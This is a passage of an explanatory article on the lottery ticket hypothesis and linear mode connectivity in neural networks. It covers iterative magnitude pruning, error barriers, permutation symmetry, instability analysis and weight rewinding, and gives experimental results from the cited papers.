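# The lottery ticket hypothesis and mode connectivity: what the experiments found and what theory explains

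## Background: training runs, pruning masks and error barriers

The lottery ticket hypothesis and mode connectivity are two findings about artificial neural networks, the layered functions behind most current machine learning. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network that could have been trained alone to about the same accuracy. Frankle and Carbin proposed it in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) after finding such networks by training a large one, deleting its smallest weights and resetting the rest to their starting values. Mode connectivity concerns trained networks. Two networks trained separately have very different weights, but one can usually find a path from one set of weights to the other along which the network always performs well.

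Many groups have replicated both findings, but they have had less success explaining them. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tries to explain mode connectivity after calling it a phenomenon that "defies explanation entirely". The two topics belong together because the best account of when lottery tickets work relies on testing for straight paths of low loss between trained networks.

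### Weights, loss and error

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, usually adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. ReLU, the most familiar such function, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. One of Frankle and Carbin's networks classifies images of handwritten digits. Its 784 pixel values feed a hidden layer of 300 neurons, which feeds another of 100, which feeds 10 outputs, one per digit. Not counting biases, the network has 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 weights. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) also uses larger image classifiers,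 including ResNet-20 (274,000 weights) and VGG-16 (14.7 million).

Training is the search for good weights. It starts from a random initialisation, in which every weight gets a small random value. The training program then measures how wrong the network's outputs are, computes the gradient (the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise that wrongness fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way:

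new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The number η is the learning rate. Computing the gradient on all the data at every step would take too long, so in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 63,000 steps, with 128 images per step, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The training set has 50,000 images, so one run went through it about 160 times.

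Specialists in numerical optimisation have long distrusted gradient descent. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) lists their reasons: the method can converge slowly, depends heavily on step size and starting point, and easily gets stuck at suboptimal points. Neural networks still train well with it. The lottery ticket hypothesis is relevant to the dependence on starting point, and mode connectivity concerns how the points where training stops are related to one another.

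A training run starts from random initial weights. The examples then arrive in random order, and many training programs also make small random changes to each image, such as shifting or mirroring it. Frankle and colleagues call this later randomness SGD noise. An experimenter can hold the initial weights fixed and vary only the SGD noise, and whether this was done matters for interpreting the results.

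Papers in this literature measure a network's mistakes by error and by loss. Error is the percentage of examples that the network labels incorrectly, and accuracy is the percentage it labels correctly. People usually care about error, but it is useless for computing gradients because a tiny change in the weights normally changes no predicted label. Training therefore lowers the loss, which is a smoother quantity. When the target is a number, the loss is usually the squared difference between output and target. When the target is a label, it is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.51 has a loss of 0.67, though both label the example correctly. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito,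 Yamada and colleagues, 2025) points out that multiplying all the output scores by the same positive constant changes the loss but none of the predicted labels. Two networks can therefore have the same error but different losses, so a result about one measure may not hold for the other.

Both measures are calculated on a data set. Performance on the training data shows how well the search went, while performance on test data, which the training program never used, shows whether the network has learned anything that generalises. The two can differ widely. Nearly all of Frankle and Carbin's digit networks, pruned or not, labelled every training image correctly by the end, so the comparison had to rest on test accuracy and speed of learning.

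### Pruning and masks

Pruning a network means removing some of its weights. Magnitude pruning, the standard method, ranks the weights by absolute value and removes the smallest. If a network had four weights, 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7, pruning half of them would remove −0.05 and 0.4.

A mask is a list with a one for each weight kept and a zero for each weight removed. In this example, the mask is (1, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the mask and the weights entry by entry gives the pruned network, written m ⊙ W. The mask then stays fixed, so removed weights remain at zero through any further training. Because the mask contains no weight values, it can be applied to the trained weights that produced it, to the network's initial weights, or to new random weights. Most lottery ticket experiments change either the mask or the weights and keep the other fixed.

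Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, trace pruning to the late 1980s. Nearly every method in the 81 papers they surveyed follows the same loop: train the network to convergence, score the weights, prune, train a little more to recover the lost accuracy, and perhaps repeat. They criticize the papers for rarely comparing methods under equal conditions, but they agree that pruning by magnitude shrinks networks substantially without loss of accuracy, and that light pruning sometimes even improves it. Frankle and colleagues say that pruning after training can usually remove around 90% of the weights. Removing weights does not automatically make a network faster, because ordinary hardware cannot easily exploit scattered zeros.

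Pruning methods remove weights either in a single cut or in rounds. Removing 20% of the surviving weights per round leaves 0.8ⁿ of them after n rounds, or 51% after three rounds and 11% after ten. Methods can also rank weights within each layer, as Frankle and Carbin did for their digit network, or across the whole network at once, as Frankle and colleagues did. Ranking across the whole network lets some layers lose far more weights than others, and Blalock and colleagues report that it tends to beat cutting every layer by the same share. Frankle and Carbin use "sparsity" for the percentage of weights kept, but many other authors use it for the percentage removed, so the term "weights remaining" avoids ambiguity.

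All of this concerns networks already trained at full size. If most of the weights are removed at random before training and the rest start at random values, the network generally learns more slowly and ends up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin started from the puzzle of why a tenth of the weights can be enough to represent the trained solution but not enough to learn it.

### Networks as points, and the barrier between them

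A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point. The digit network above is one point in a 266,200-dimensional space. Every point has a loss, which can be pictured as its height. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. A mode is a point with low loss where a training run has ended.

Between two points W₁ and W₂ of the same architecture runs a straight line. The network at position α on it has the weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, so each weight is a blend of its two end values. Nobody trains these in-between networks. The experimenter builds each one by arithmetic and measures its error. Frankle and colleagues, who used 30 evenly spaced positions, define the height of the error barrier as

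max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

where E is the error. In words, it is the highest error on the line minus the mean of the errors at its two ends. Putting loss in place of error gives the loss barrier, and following a curve instead of the line gives the barrier along that curve. Two networks are mode connected if some path between them has a barrier of about zero, and linearly mode connected if the straight line does. "About zero" needs a number, and Frankle and colleagues chose 2 percentage points of error, partly to allow for noise and partly because earlier researchers had found rises of that size along their curved paths.

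A rival convention subtracts something slightly different. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, compare the loss at each position with the value it would have there if it changed evenly from one end to the other:

max over α of { L(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − [αL(W₁) + (1 − α)L(W₂)] }

The two formulas give the same barrier when both ends have the same error. If the ends have errors of 6% and 10% and error rises linearly between them, the mean convention gives a barrier of 2 points (10 minus the mean of 8), right at the threshold, while the straight-line convention gives none. The two results never differ by more than half the gap between the ends. Both conventions also subtract the same amount at the midpoint, where barriers usually peak, according to Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. The choice therefore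 rarely changes a conclusion, though it can in borderline cases, and the field has not settled on one convention. Ito and colleagues use the straight line, while Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, use the mean and require ends of roughly equal loss.

### Reordering the neurons

Distance and direction in weight space can be misleading because very different points can represent the same function. If two neurons in a hidden layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same sum with its terms in a different order. This property is called permutation symmetry. For a network f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the nonlinear function, reordering the neurons replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ for some permutation matrix P, and the two changes cancel. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) show in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise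 to permutation saddles* that a network with d − 1 hidden layers of n distinct neurons each has (n!)^(d−1) equivalent versions. The digit network, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, has 300! × 100! equivalent versions, a number with 773 digits.

The smallest useful case fits on a few lines. Let the target be f(x) = x, on the two inputs 1 and −1. Network A has two ReLU neurons, which we can write as pairs of input weight and output weight: (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first neuron handles the positive input and the second the negative one, and the output is exactly x. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and is just as exact. Now go a fraction t of the way along the straight line from A to B. The neurons there are

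(1 − 2t, 1 − 2t) and (−(1 − 2t), −(1 − 2t))

and since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the output works out to (1 − 2t)²x. It falls short of the target by 4t(1 − t)x, so the squared loss on either input is 16t²(1 − t)². A tenth of the way along, the loss is 0.13. Halfway it is 1, because there each weight is the average of 1 and −1 and the whole network is zero. With no loss at either end, both conventions give a loss barrier of 1, between two networks that compute the same thing. (Add a third neuron and a bent path leads from A to B with no loss anywhere on it.)

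The example also shows how much the size of a barrier can depend on the measure. If the task were only to give the sign of x, every network along the line would be right except the one at the exact midpoint, which outputs zero, so the error barrier would almost disappear. Real classifiers usually do have an error barrier. Sharma and colleagues note that the line between two reordered copies of one trained network tends to cross a high barrier.

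We should expect independent training runs to produce neurons in different orders. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the usual random initialisations favour no order and gradient training treats every order alike, so the random starting weights determine which neuron takes on which role. Researchers therefore align two networks before comparing or averaging them, by reordering the neurons of one to match the other as closely as possible. In the toy case, alignment turns B into A and the barrier vanishes. Networks also have other symmetries. With ReLU, for example, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the function unchanged.

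### What would count as an explanation

An explanation of lottery tickets or mode connectivity should let us derive from the architecture, data and training method when the phenomenon appears and how large it is. For lottery tickets, this means deriving how few weights can remain without reducing accuracy, and in which networks. For mode connectivity, it means deriving how high the error barrier is, and at what network width or after how much training it disappears.

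In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call for a theory that starts from first principles and makes quantitative predictions that experiments can check. This is ambitious but possible in principle. They observe that the architecture, data, objective and learning rule (which includes the initialisation) completely specify a training run, and that one can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is complexity. They give a partial example of such a theory, which concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. When a network trains with gradients computed on the full data set, its sharpness typically rises until it is near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. At a learning rate of 0.02, this limit is 100. In a direction with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent on a bowl-shaped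 (quadratic) loss multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. Later work explains why real networks stay near this limit instead of diverging, but there is still no quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises towards it in realistic networks.

Much of the work on lottery tickets and mode connectivity offers less than a full explanation. Some results are existence proofs, which show that a sufficiently large network contains a good subnetwork or that a path of low loss joins two solutions. Such a proof can be correct and still leave open whether SGD finds these subnetworks or solutions, or whether "sufficiently large" covers any network that people actually train. Other work identifies a correlate, a measured quantity that rises and falls with the phenomenon across experiments. For example,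 Frankle and colleagues found that their sparsest subnetworks reached full accuracy only if runs with different SGD noise ended up linearly connected. A correlate can predict the phenomenon very well, but both may be effects of a common cause.

A causal account identifies a mechanism and predicts what will happen when an experimenter changes only that mechanism. Neuron order causally explains the barrier between the two-neuron networks because it accounts for the whole curve 16t²(1 − t)², and undoing the swap removes the barrier completely. The barrier between networks from separate training runs is harder to explain because their neurons seldom match one for one, and only experiments can show how much of it comes from order alone.

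## What the lottery ticket experiments found

The lottery ticket hypothesis grew out of the engineering problem of fitting large trained networks onto small devices. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) alternated between pruning the smallest weights and training the rest further. They cut AlexNet, which classifies photographs, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and a full-size VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy. They also pruned the digit network from the background section to about 8% of its weights, and its error fell slightly, from 1.64% to 1.59%.

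However, networks that small are usually hard to train from scratch. Han and colleagues advised training a pruned network further from its surviving weights, because gradient descent often fails to find a good solution again once some layers have new random values. *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning* (2018) compared the two approaches on networks that had lost whole filters (groups of weights that detect one pattern). A pruned ResNet-56 reached an error of 6.94% on CIFAR when training continued from the surviving weights, and 8.69% when it restarted from random ones. The gap was much smaller for a pruned VGG-16, at 0.28 percentage points.

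Han and colleagues had not considered resetting the surviving weights to their original random values, which is what Frankle and Carbin did.

### The hypothesis

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork that, when trained alone from its original starting weights, can match or exceed the full network's test accuracy in the same number of training steps or fewer.

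The formal version compares two training runs. Let W₀ be the initial weights. Train the full network, find the step j at which its loss is lowest on a validation set (examples held out from training), and call its test accuracy at that step a. Then choose a mask m, start again from m ⊙ W₀ and train in the same way with the mask fixed. This run has its lowest validation loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask exists for which

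j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |W₀|

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |W₀| is the number of weights in the full network. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork, together with its starting weights, a winning ticket, because it was lucky in the random draw of initial values.

The hypothesis is only that such a mask exists. It doesn't specify how to find the mask, which may depend on information that only training provides. One good mask is enough to confirm the hypothesis for a particular network, but a failed search doesn't refute it, because a network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, far too many to check, and a better search might have succeeded. The symbol ≪ ("much less than") has no exact threshold, but most of the tickets that Frankle and Carbin reported had less than a fifth of the original weights.

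### Training, pruning and resetting

Their search method, now usually called iterative magnitude pruning (IMP), goes as follows for the digit network:

1. Give the network random weights W₀ and save a copy.
2. Train it for 50,000 steps.
3. In each hidden layer, remove the 20% of surviving weights that have the smallest absolute values after training. In the output layer, remove 10%.
4. Set the remaining weights back to their saved values in W₀.
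5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is as small as desired.

A candidate ticket combines the mask found after training with the weights the network had before training. For example, the four-weight network from the background section had trained weights of 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7. If its initial weights were 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, pruning half of them gives the mask (1, 0, 0, 1), and the candidate ticket starts at 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.4. The second weight is pruned even though it started larger than the first, because only its size after training counts.

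After seven rounds, 21.1% of the digit network's weights remain, or about 56,000, and after fifteen rounds 3.6% remain, or about 9,500. These percentages are slightly higher than the 0.8⁷ = 21.0% and 0.8¹⁵ = 3.5% that would remain if every layer lost 20% per round, because the output layer shrinks more slowly.

Han and colleagues had carried the trained weights over from one pruning round to the next. In an early draft, Frankle and Carbin tried this too, then reset the resulting subnetworks to W₀ and trained them. The masks were nearly as good as those found by resetting the weights in every round, which helped only at very small sizes.

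### Results on digits and photographs

The digit experiments used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Frankle and Carbin set aside 5,000 of the training images for validation. They trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight, and repeated the whole procedure from five random initialisations.

The network learned faster after each round of pruning until 21% of its weights remained, at which point it reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. Further pruning slowed learning again. Test accuracy also rose at first, and it didn't fall back to the full network's level until only 3.6% of the weights remained.

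The 38% figure covers only the training steps in the final run. Finding the 21% ticket first takes seven complete training runs, so the faster eighth run saves nothing overall. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) treats this as the main practical limitation, since nobody has a practical way to identify the tickets before training.

The 3.6% figure depends on the optimizer and the size of the starting network. When Frankle and Carbin replaced Adam with plain SGD at a high learning rate, the digit network kept its training speed with less than 1% of its weights. They also varied the size of the starting network. Whatever the original size, the tickets' accuracy fell back to the full network's when between about 9,000 and 15,000 weights remained. Starting with a bigger network therefore lowers the percentage without making the ticket smaller.

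For a harder task, they trained three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer weights than a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every input. Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 have two, four and six convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers. The speed-ups below compare how many training steps the networks needed to reach their lowest validation loss.

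| | Conv-2 | Conv-4 | Conv-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights in fully connected layers | 99% | 89% | 35% |
| Validation accuracy of the full network | 67.6% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| Largest speed-up of a ticket | 3.5× | 3.5× | 2.5× |
| Largest gain in test accuracy | 3.4 points | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |

These effects are much larger than on digits, where the full network already made few mistakes. But the full networks here are weak classifiers by CIFAR-10 standards, and pruning may have produced part of the gain by reducing overfitting (learning accidents of the training set). Dropout, which also reduces overfitting by switching off a random subset of neurons at each training step, raised the full Conv-4 network's validation accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% without pruning. The best Conv-4 ticket without dropout reached 78.6%, only a point higher. Tickets still helped when trained with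 dropout, reaching 82.6% with 7.6% of the weights left.

### What the controls rule out

A sparse network might train well because of its mask, its starting weights or the match between them. The most important control keeps the mask and draws new starting weights from the original random distribution. Frankle and Carbin did this three times for each of the five tickets from the digit experiments, giving 15 control networks at every size.

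At 21% of the weights, the reinitialised controls took 2.51 times as many steps as the tickets to reach their lowest validation loss, and they were half a percentage point less accurate. If the full network needs 100 steps, the ticket needs 62 and the reinitialised ticket about 156. The two tickets have the same structure and differ only in their initial weights, so the mask alone can't explain how well the digit network's tickets train.

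*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same result from a small rerun. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 reached 84.87% accuracy at full size. With 10% of its weights, it reached 83.72% from the original initialisation and 80.92% from a new one. The original initialisation was clearly better, but the subnetwork was still not a winning ticket by the strict definition, because it fell more than a point short of the full network. With 30% of the weights, the shortfall was only 0.13 points.

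An early draft of Frankle and Carbin's paper included another control, which kept the surviving initial weights but shuffled their positions within each layer. The shuffled networks did slightly worse than the reinitialised ones. A good set of starting values is therefore not enough if the values are on the wrong connections.

Comparing reinitialised tickets with randomly masked networks tests whether a ticket's structure helps without its original weights. The reinitialised tickets did better on digits, but Frankle and Carbin found no significant difference on the convolutional networks. The digit network may be a special case because the edges of MNIST images are mostly blank. Han and colleagues had plotted which of its first-layer weights survive pruning and found them concentrated on the central pixels, where the digits are. A mask like that contains useful information about the images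 whatever the weights are. For the convolutional networks, a ticket's advantage seems to come almost entirely from combining the mask with the original initial weights.

One-shot pruning, which trains the network once and makes a single cut, also finds winning tickets, so the phenomenon doesn't depend on many rounds of retraining. However, one-shot tickets are larger than iterative ones. In a draft that used slightly different training settings, one-shot tickets had dropped back to the full network's performance with 10% to 15% of the weights left, while iterative tickets didn't drop back to it until about 3% were left. Since the hypothesis is about existence, the smaller figure is more informative because it puts a tighter upper limit on how many weights a ticket needs. Pruning less per round also helps, but it requires more training runs. Getting down to 5% of the weights takes 28 runs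 at 10% per round and about half as many at 20%.

Frankle and Carbin checked several simpler accounts of what makes the initial weights good:

- The surviving weights might have started close to their final values, so that little training was left to do. In fact they moved further during training than the other weights did.
- The surviving weights might simply be those that started out large. Most of them did come from the outer parts of the initial distribution, and weights that began near zero mostly disappeared in the first few rounds. But removing the smallest initial weights without training first did not produce winning tickets.
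- The exact starting values might be essential. They are not. Random noise with half the spread of the initial weights barely changed accuracy, and even with noise three times that spread, the tickets still did better than reinitialised ones.

The noise result is odd because noise that large overwhelms the original values, so much of the benefit must come from something coarser than the exact numbers. The reinitialisation control redraws both the sign and the size of every weight, so it cannot separate their effects. Later experiments changed sign and size one at a time.

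### The untested conjecture

The hypothesis is only that a good subnetwork exists. Frankle and Carbin separately suggested, as an "untested conjecture", that the full network trains well because of this subnetwork. They proposed that SGD singles out and trains a group of weights that happened to start at good values. On this view, a dense network is easier to train than a sparse one because it has more subnetworks from which training might recover a winning ticket.

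The experiments train the subnetwork alone, so they cannot settle the conjecture, which concerns how the same weights behave when trained together with the rest of the network. A full network could contain a winning ticket and still succeed for some other reason.

In the digit networks, tickets from larger starting networks were more accurate than tickets of the same size from smaller ones. This seems to fit the conjecture, since larger networks have more subnetworks to choose from. But Frankle and Carbin point out that a larger network also has more neurons over which to spread the same number of connections, so it can form sparse structures that a smaller one cannot. Tickets from larger networks learned only marginally faster, and they needed about as many weights as tickets from smaller networks to match the full network.

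The two claims have been easy to confuse from the start. The abstract of an early draft introduced the lottery ticket hypothesis itself as a conjecture about why large networks are easier to train. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) collected more than 30 passages from papers, lectures and websites that use the lottery metaphor this way, some of which present the conjecture as a finding. They accept that many experiments support the existence of trainable subnetworks but reject the conjecture, partly because of their own experiments.

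Researchers have found evidence of winning tickets in many kinds of network, but they have not always used the same standard of success. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists studies of language models, image generators and networks that process graphs. In models that combine images and text, researchers had difficulty finding subnetworks that matched the full model's accuracy, so they accepted ones that had 30% to 50% of the weights and kept 99% of the accuracy. Some of the language studies start from a model already trained extensively on text. Their subnetworks may be useful, but they are not winning tickets in the original sense, which requires random starting weights.

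### Trouble with deeper networks

Frankle and Carbin also tried two deeper networks on CIFAR-10, VGG-19 and a 20-layer residual network that they call Resnet-18. (A residual network has extra connections that skip over layers.) At the usual learning rate of 0.1, iterative pruning found no winning tickets in either. Unlike the smaller networks, these did no better after pruning with their original weights than with new random ones.

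Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 brought the effect back. Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero over the first part of training, also helped. With a warmup of 10,000 steps, VGG-19 could train at 0.1 and still yield winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of its weights. That figure depends on ranking the weights of all the convolutional layers together for pruning. When each layer lost the same share of its weights, the limit was 6.9%. For Resnet-18, warmup worked only up to a learning rate of 0.03, and the best results came from using 20,000 of the 30,000 training steps for warmup.

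An early draft attributed the failure to momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. In that draft's experiments, Resnet-18 produced tickets only when trained without momentum. The two explanations are similar because, with the usual fraction of 0.9, steps that keep pointing the same way build up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times their ordinary length. Switching off momentum is therefore roughly like dividing the learning rate by ten, the same reduction as going from 0.1 to 0.01.

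In the draft, this repair made tickets findable but weakened the full network they were compared with. The full network reached 89.1% accuracy without momentum and 90.8% with it. A subnetwork with 32.9% of the weights reached 90% without momentum, which counts as a success by the formal definition, but it did not match the full network trained with momentum. The smaller convolutional networks had shown a milder form of the same problem, since the usual benefits of pruning were brief or absent at the highest learning rates.

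Neither failure refutes the existence claim, because a different search might have found a suitable mask. But large steps early in training were clearly a problem, and lowering the learning rate was not enough on still larger networks. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) notes that iterative pruning finds no tickets in deeper models unless it resets the surviving weights to their values from slightly after initialisation. Frankle's later doctoral thesis makes a correspondingly narrower claim, that typical image networks contain such subnetworks "from an early point in training".

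## Why larger networks need rewinding: stability to training noise

Frankle and Carbin failed to find winning tickets in their deeper networks at the usual learning rate. Two other groups soon had the same problem in networks closer to those used in practice.

### Failed replications and the learning rate

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, pruned VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They trained each pruned network both from its original initial weights and from new random ones. They did this with starting learning rates of 0.1, which is standard, and 0.01, at which Frankle and Carbin had found tickets. The table shows test accuracy after one-shot pruning, with 20% of the convolutional weights remaining.

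| | VGG-16, rate 0.1 | VGG-16, rate 0.01 | ResNet-50, rate 0.1 | ResNet-50, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 93.76% | 92.69% | 93.48% | 91.06% |
| Pruned, original weights | 93.74% | 92.75% | 91.83% | 90.92% |
| Pruned, new random weights | 93.72% | 92.07% | 91.69% | 89.71% |

At the low learning rate of 0.01, the original weights raised accuracy by 0.7 points in VGG-16 and 1.2 points in ResNet-50. At the standard rate of 0.1, they made almost no difference. The low rate also made every network less accurate, enough that the pruned ResNet-50 with random weights at 0.1 beat the ticket at 0.01. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that small steps leave the final weights close to the initial ones, which would make the initial values matter more. When they removed whole filters instead of single weights, the original weights gave no benefit at either rate.

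Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tested the lottery ticket hypothesis on larger tasks in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and a Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, on translation. They pruned each network gradually during training, keeping between 50% and 2% of the weights, then applied the resulting masks to the original initial weights and trained again. For the Transformer, they made five masks at each sparsity and trained each one five times. The retrained networks never did as well as those pruned during training, and Gale and colleagues could not reproduce the lottery ticket effect. They thought the most likely reason was that the tasks were harder and the models larger.

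Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, argued that even some of the successes depended on undertrained full networks. They trained ResNet-20 at a learning rate of 0.005 for 78 epochs (passes through the training data), about as long as Frankle and Carbin had. The full network reached 88.0% accuracy, the ticket 87.1% and the reinitialised subnetwork 80.3%. After 160 epochs, the accuracies were 89.6%, 87.4% and 82.9%, so the gap between the full network and the ticket grew from 0.9 points to 2.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3% in 160 epochs, almost five points above the ticket trained at 0.005.

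They therefore proposed a stricter definition of a winning ticket. On CIFAR-10, it would have to come within half a point of the full network trained as well as possible. It would also have to beat reinitialised subnetworks by more than half a point, whatever learning rate those used, and clearly beat a small dense network with the same number of weights. No method they tested found a ticket that met all these conditions.

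This standard is right for anyone who wants to replace a full network with a sparse one, but it may be too strict for the scientific question. If a ticket reaches 87.4% and the same mask with new weights reaches 82.9%, the difference still needs explaining, even if better training would beat both. The complaint also leaves open why the learning rate should determine whether the original weights help.

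### Splitting a training run in two

Frankle and colleagues approached the puzzle by asking how much the outcome of training depends on SGD noise. Their method, instability analysis, has four steps:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two identical copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end with different SGD noise.
4. Measure the error barrier on the straight line between the two results.

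If the barrier is below 2 percentage points, the network at step k counts as stable. Every network is stable if k is the last step, since the copies are then identical, so the interesting result is how early stability begins. The barrier for each k is the average of nine comparisons, from three initialisations and three runs of each.

At k = 0 only the digit network was stable, with its error rising by less than one point. For all the larger networks, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from the same weights. These networks became stable later in training, ResNet-20 at step 2,000 (about 3% of the way through) and VGG-16 at step 1,000. On ImageNet, measured by test error, ResNet-50 became stable at epoch 18 (20% of training) and Inception-v3 at epoch 28 (16%). Measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later than that, and Inception-v3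 did not become stable at any step tested.

One simple explanation for this is that copies made later have less time to drift apart. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps regardless of k, restarting the learning rate schedule each time. The barriers were the same as in the original runs.

The networks became stable well before they had finished learning. When ResNet-20 became stable, its test error was about 25%, against 8.3% at the end of training, and its weights were still closer to their initial values than to their final ones. The two copies also finished far apart, separated by more than half the distance that ResNet-20 covers in a whole training run, yet every network on the line between them was about as accurate as the copies themselves.

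The result has held up in other networks. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and the loss along the line is again lower when the split comes later. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists a shared early stretch of training as one of the two usual conditions for linear mode connectivity. A later section covers the other condition, aligning the neurons of separately trained networks.

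### Rewinding to a stable step

Frankle and colleagues then changed one step of iterative magnitude pruning. After each round, they used a method called rewinding, which sets the surviving weights back to their values at step k of the full network's training. Frankle and Carbin had used k = 0.

The four-weight network from earlier had initial weights of 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4 and the mask (1, 0, 0, 1). If its weights had become 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.5 by step k, the original method would still start the subnetwork at 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.4, while rewinding would start it at 0.3, 0, 0 and −0.5. The subnetwork then trains for the remaining steps with its mask fixed.

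The next table gives the results for the four networks that were unstable at initialisation. Each was pruned about as far as possible while still matching the full network for some value of k, which left 16.8% of the weights in ResNet-20 and 1.5% in VGG-16.

| | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full network | 91.7% | 93.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Pruned by magnitude, k = 0 | 88.5% | 90.9% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
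| Pruned at random, k = 0 | 88.6% | 89.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |
| When the magnitude-pruned network becomes stable | step 500 (0.8%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

When rewound to step 0, all four subnetworks fell 2.4 to 3.2 points short of full accuracy, and three did about as well as subnetworks with random masks. They reached full accuracy when rewound to later steps, close to the steps where they became stable. For the ImageNet networks, this was long before the full network became stable.

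The same pattern appeared in the settings that Frankle and Carbin had used to find tickets in their deeper networks. At a learning rate of 0.01, the ResNet-20 subnetwork was stable from step 0 and reached 89.0% accuracy, against 88.8% for the full network. With warmup, it was also stable from step 0 and reached 89.6%, against 89.7%. Frankle and Carbin had chosen these settings only because they made tickets findable, so the subnetworks' stability is good evidence that stability and finding tickets are linked.

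Rewinding largely answers the complaint about weak baselines, because the rewound ResNet-20 matches a full network trained at the standard rate. But it changes the hypothesis to the claim that, for some small k, there is a mask m for which m ⊙ Wₖ, trained alone for the remaining steps, matches the full network. Frankle and colleagues therefore call these subnetworks "matching" rather than "winning tickets" when k is above zero. Ma and colleagues treat rewinding as a separate subject, on the grounds that the lottery ticket hypothesis is about initial weights.

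The change matters more than the size of k suggests. Step 500 is less than 1% of ResNet-20's training, but by then the full network's error has already fallen from 90%, the rate for random guessing among ten classes, to about 30%. The weights at that step are therefore no longer just a lucky draw, since the whole dense network has helped to shape them. (Why a mask made at the end of training should suit weights from near the beginning is a question for the next section.)

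### Does a subnetwork match only when it is stable?

Frankle and colleagues found a link between matching and stability only in extremely sparse subnetworks, and it does not extend to unpruned networks. An unpruned ResNet-20 matches itself by definition, yet it is unstable until step 2,000. Two runs can be equally accurate even with a high barrier between their solutions, so instability does not reduce the accuracy of a network with plenty of weights.

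To see where the link begins, they measured ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at many sparsities. They counted a subnetwork as matching if its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the full network's at any rewinding step.

| Weights remaining | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Even random masks match | above 80% | above 16.8% |
| Only magnitude-pruned subnetworks match | 80% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% |
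| Matching and stability begin at about the same step | 51.2% to 13.4% | 6.9% to 1.5% |

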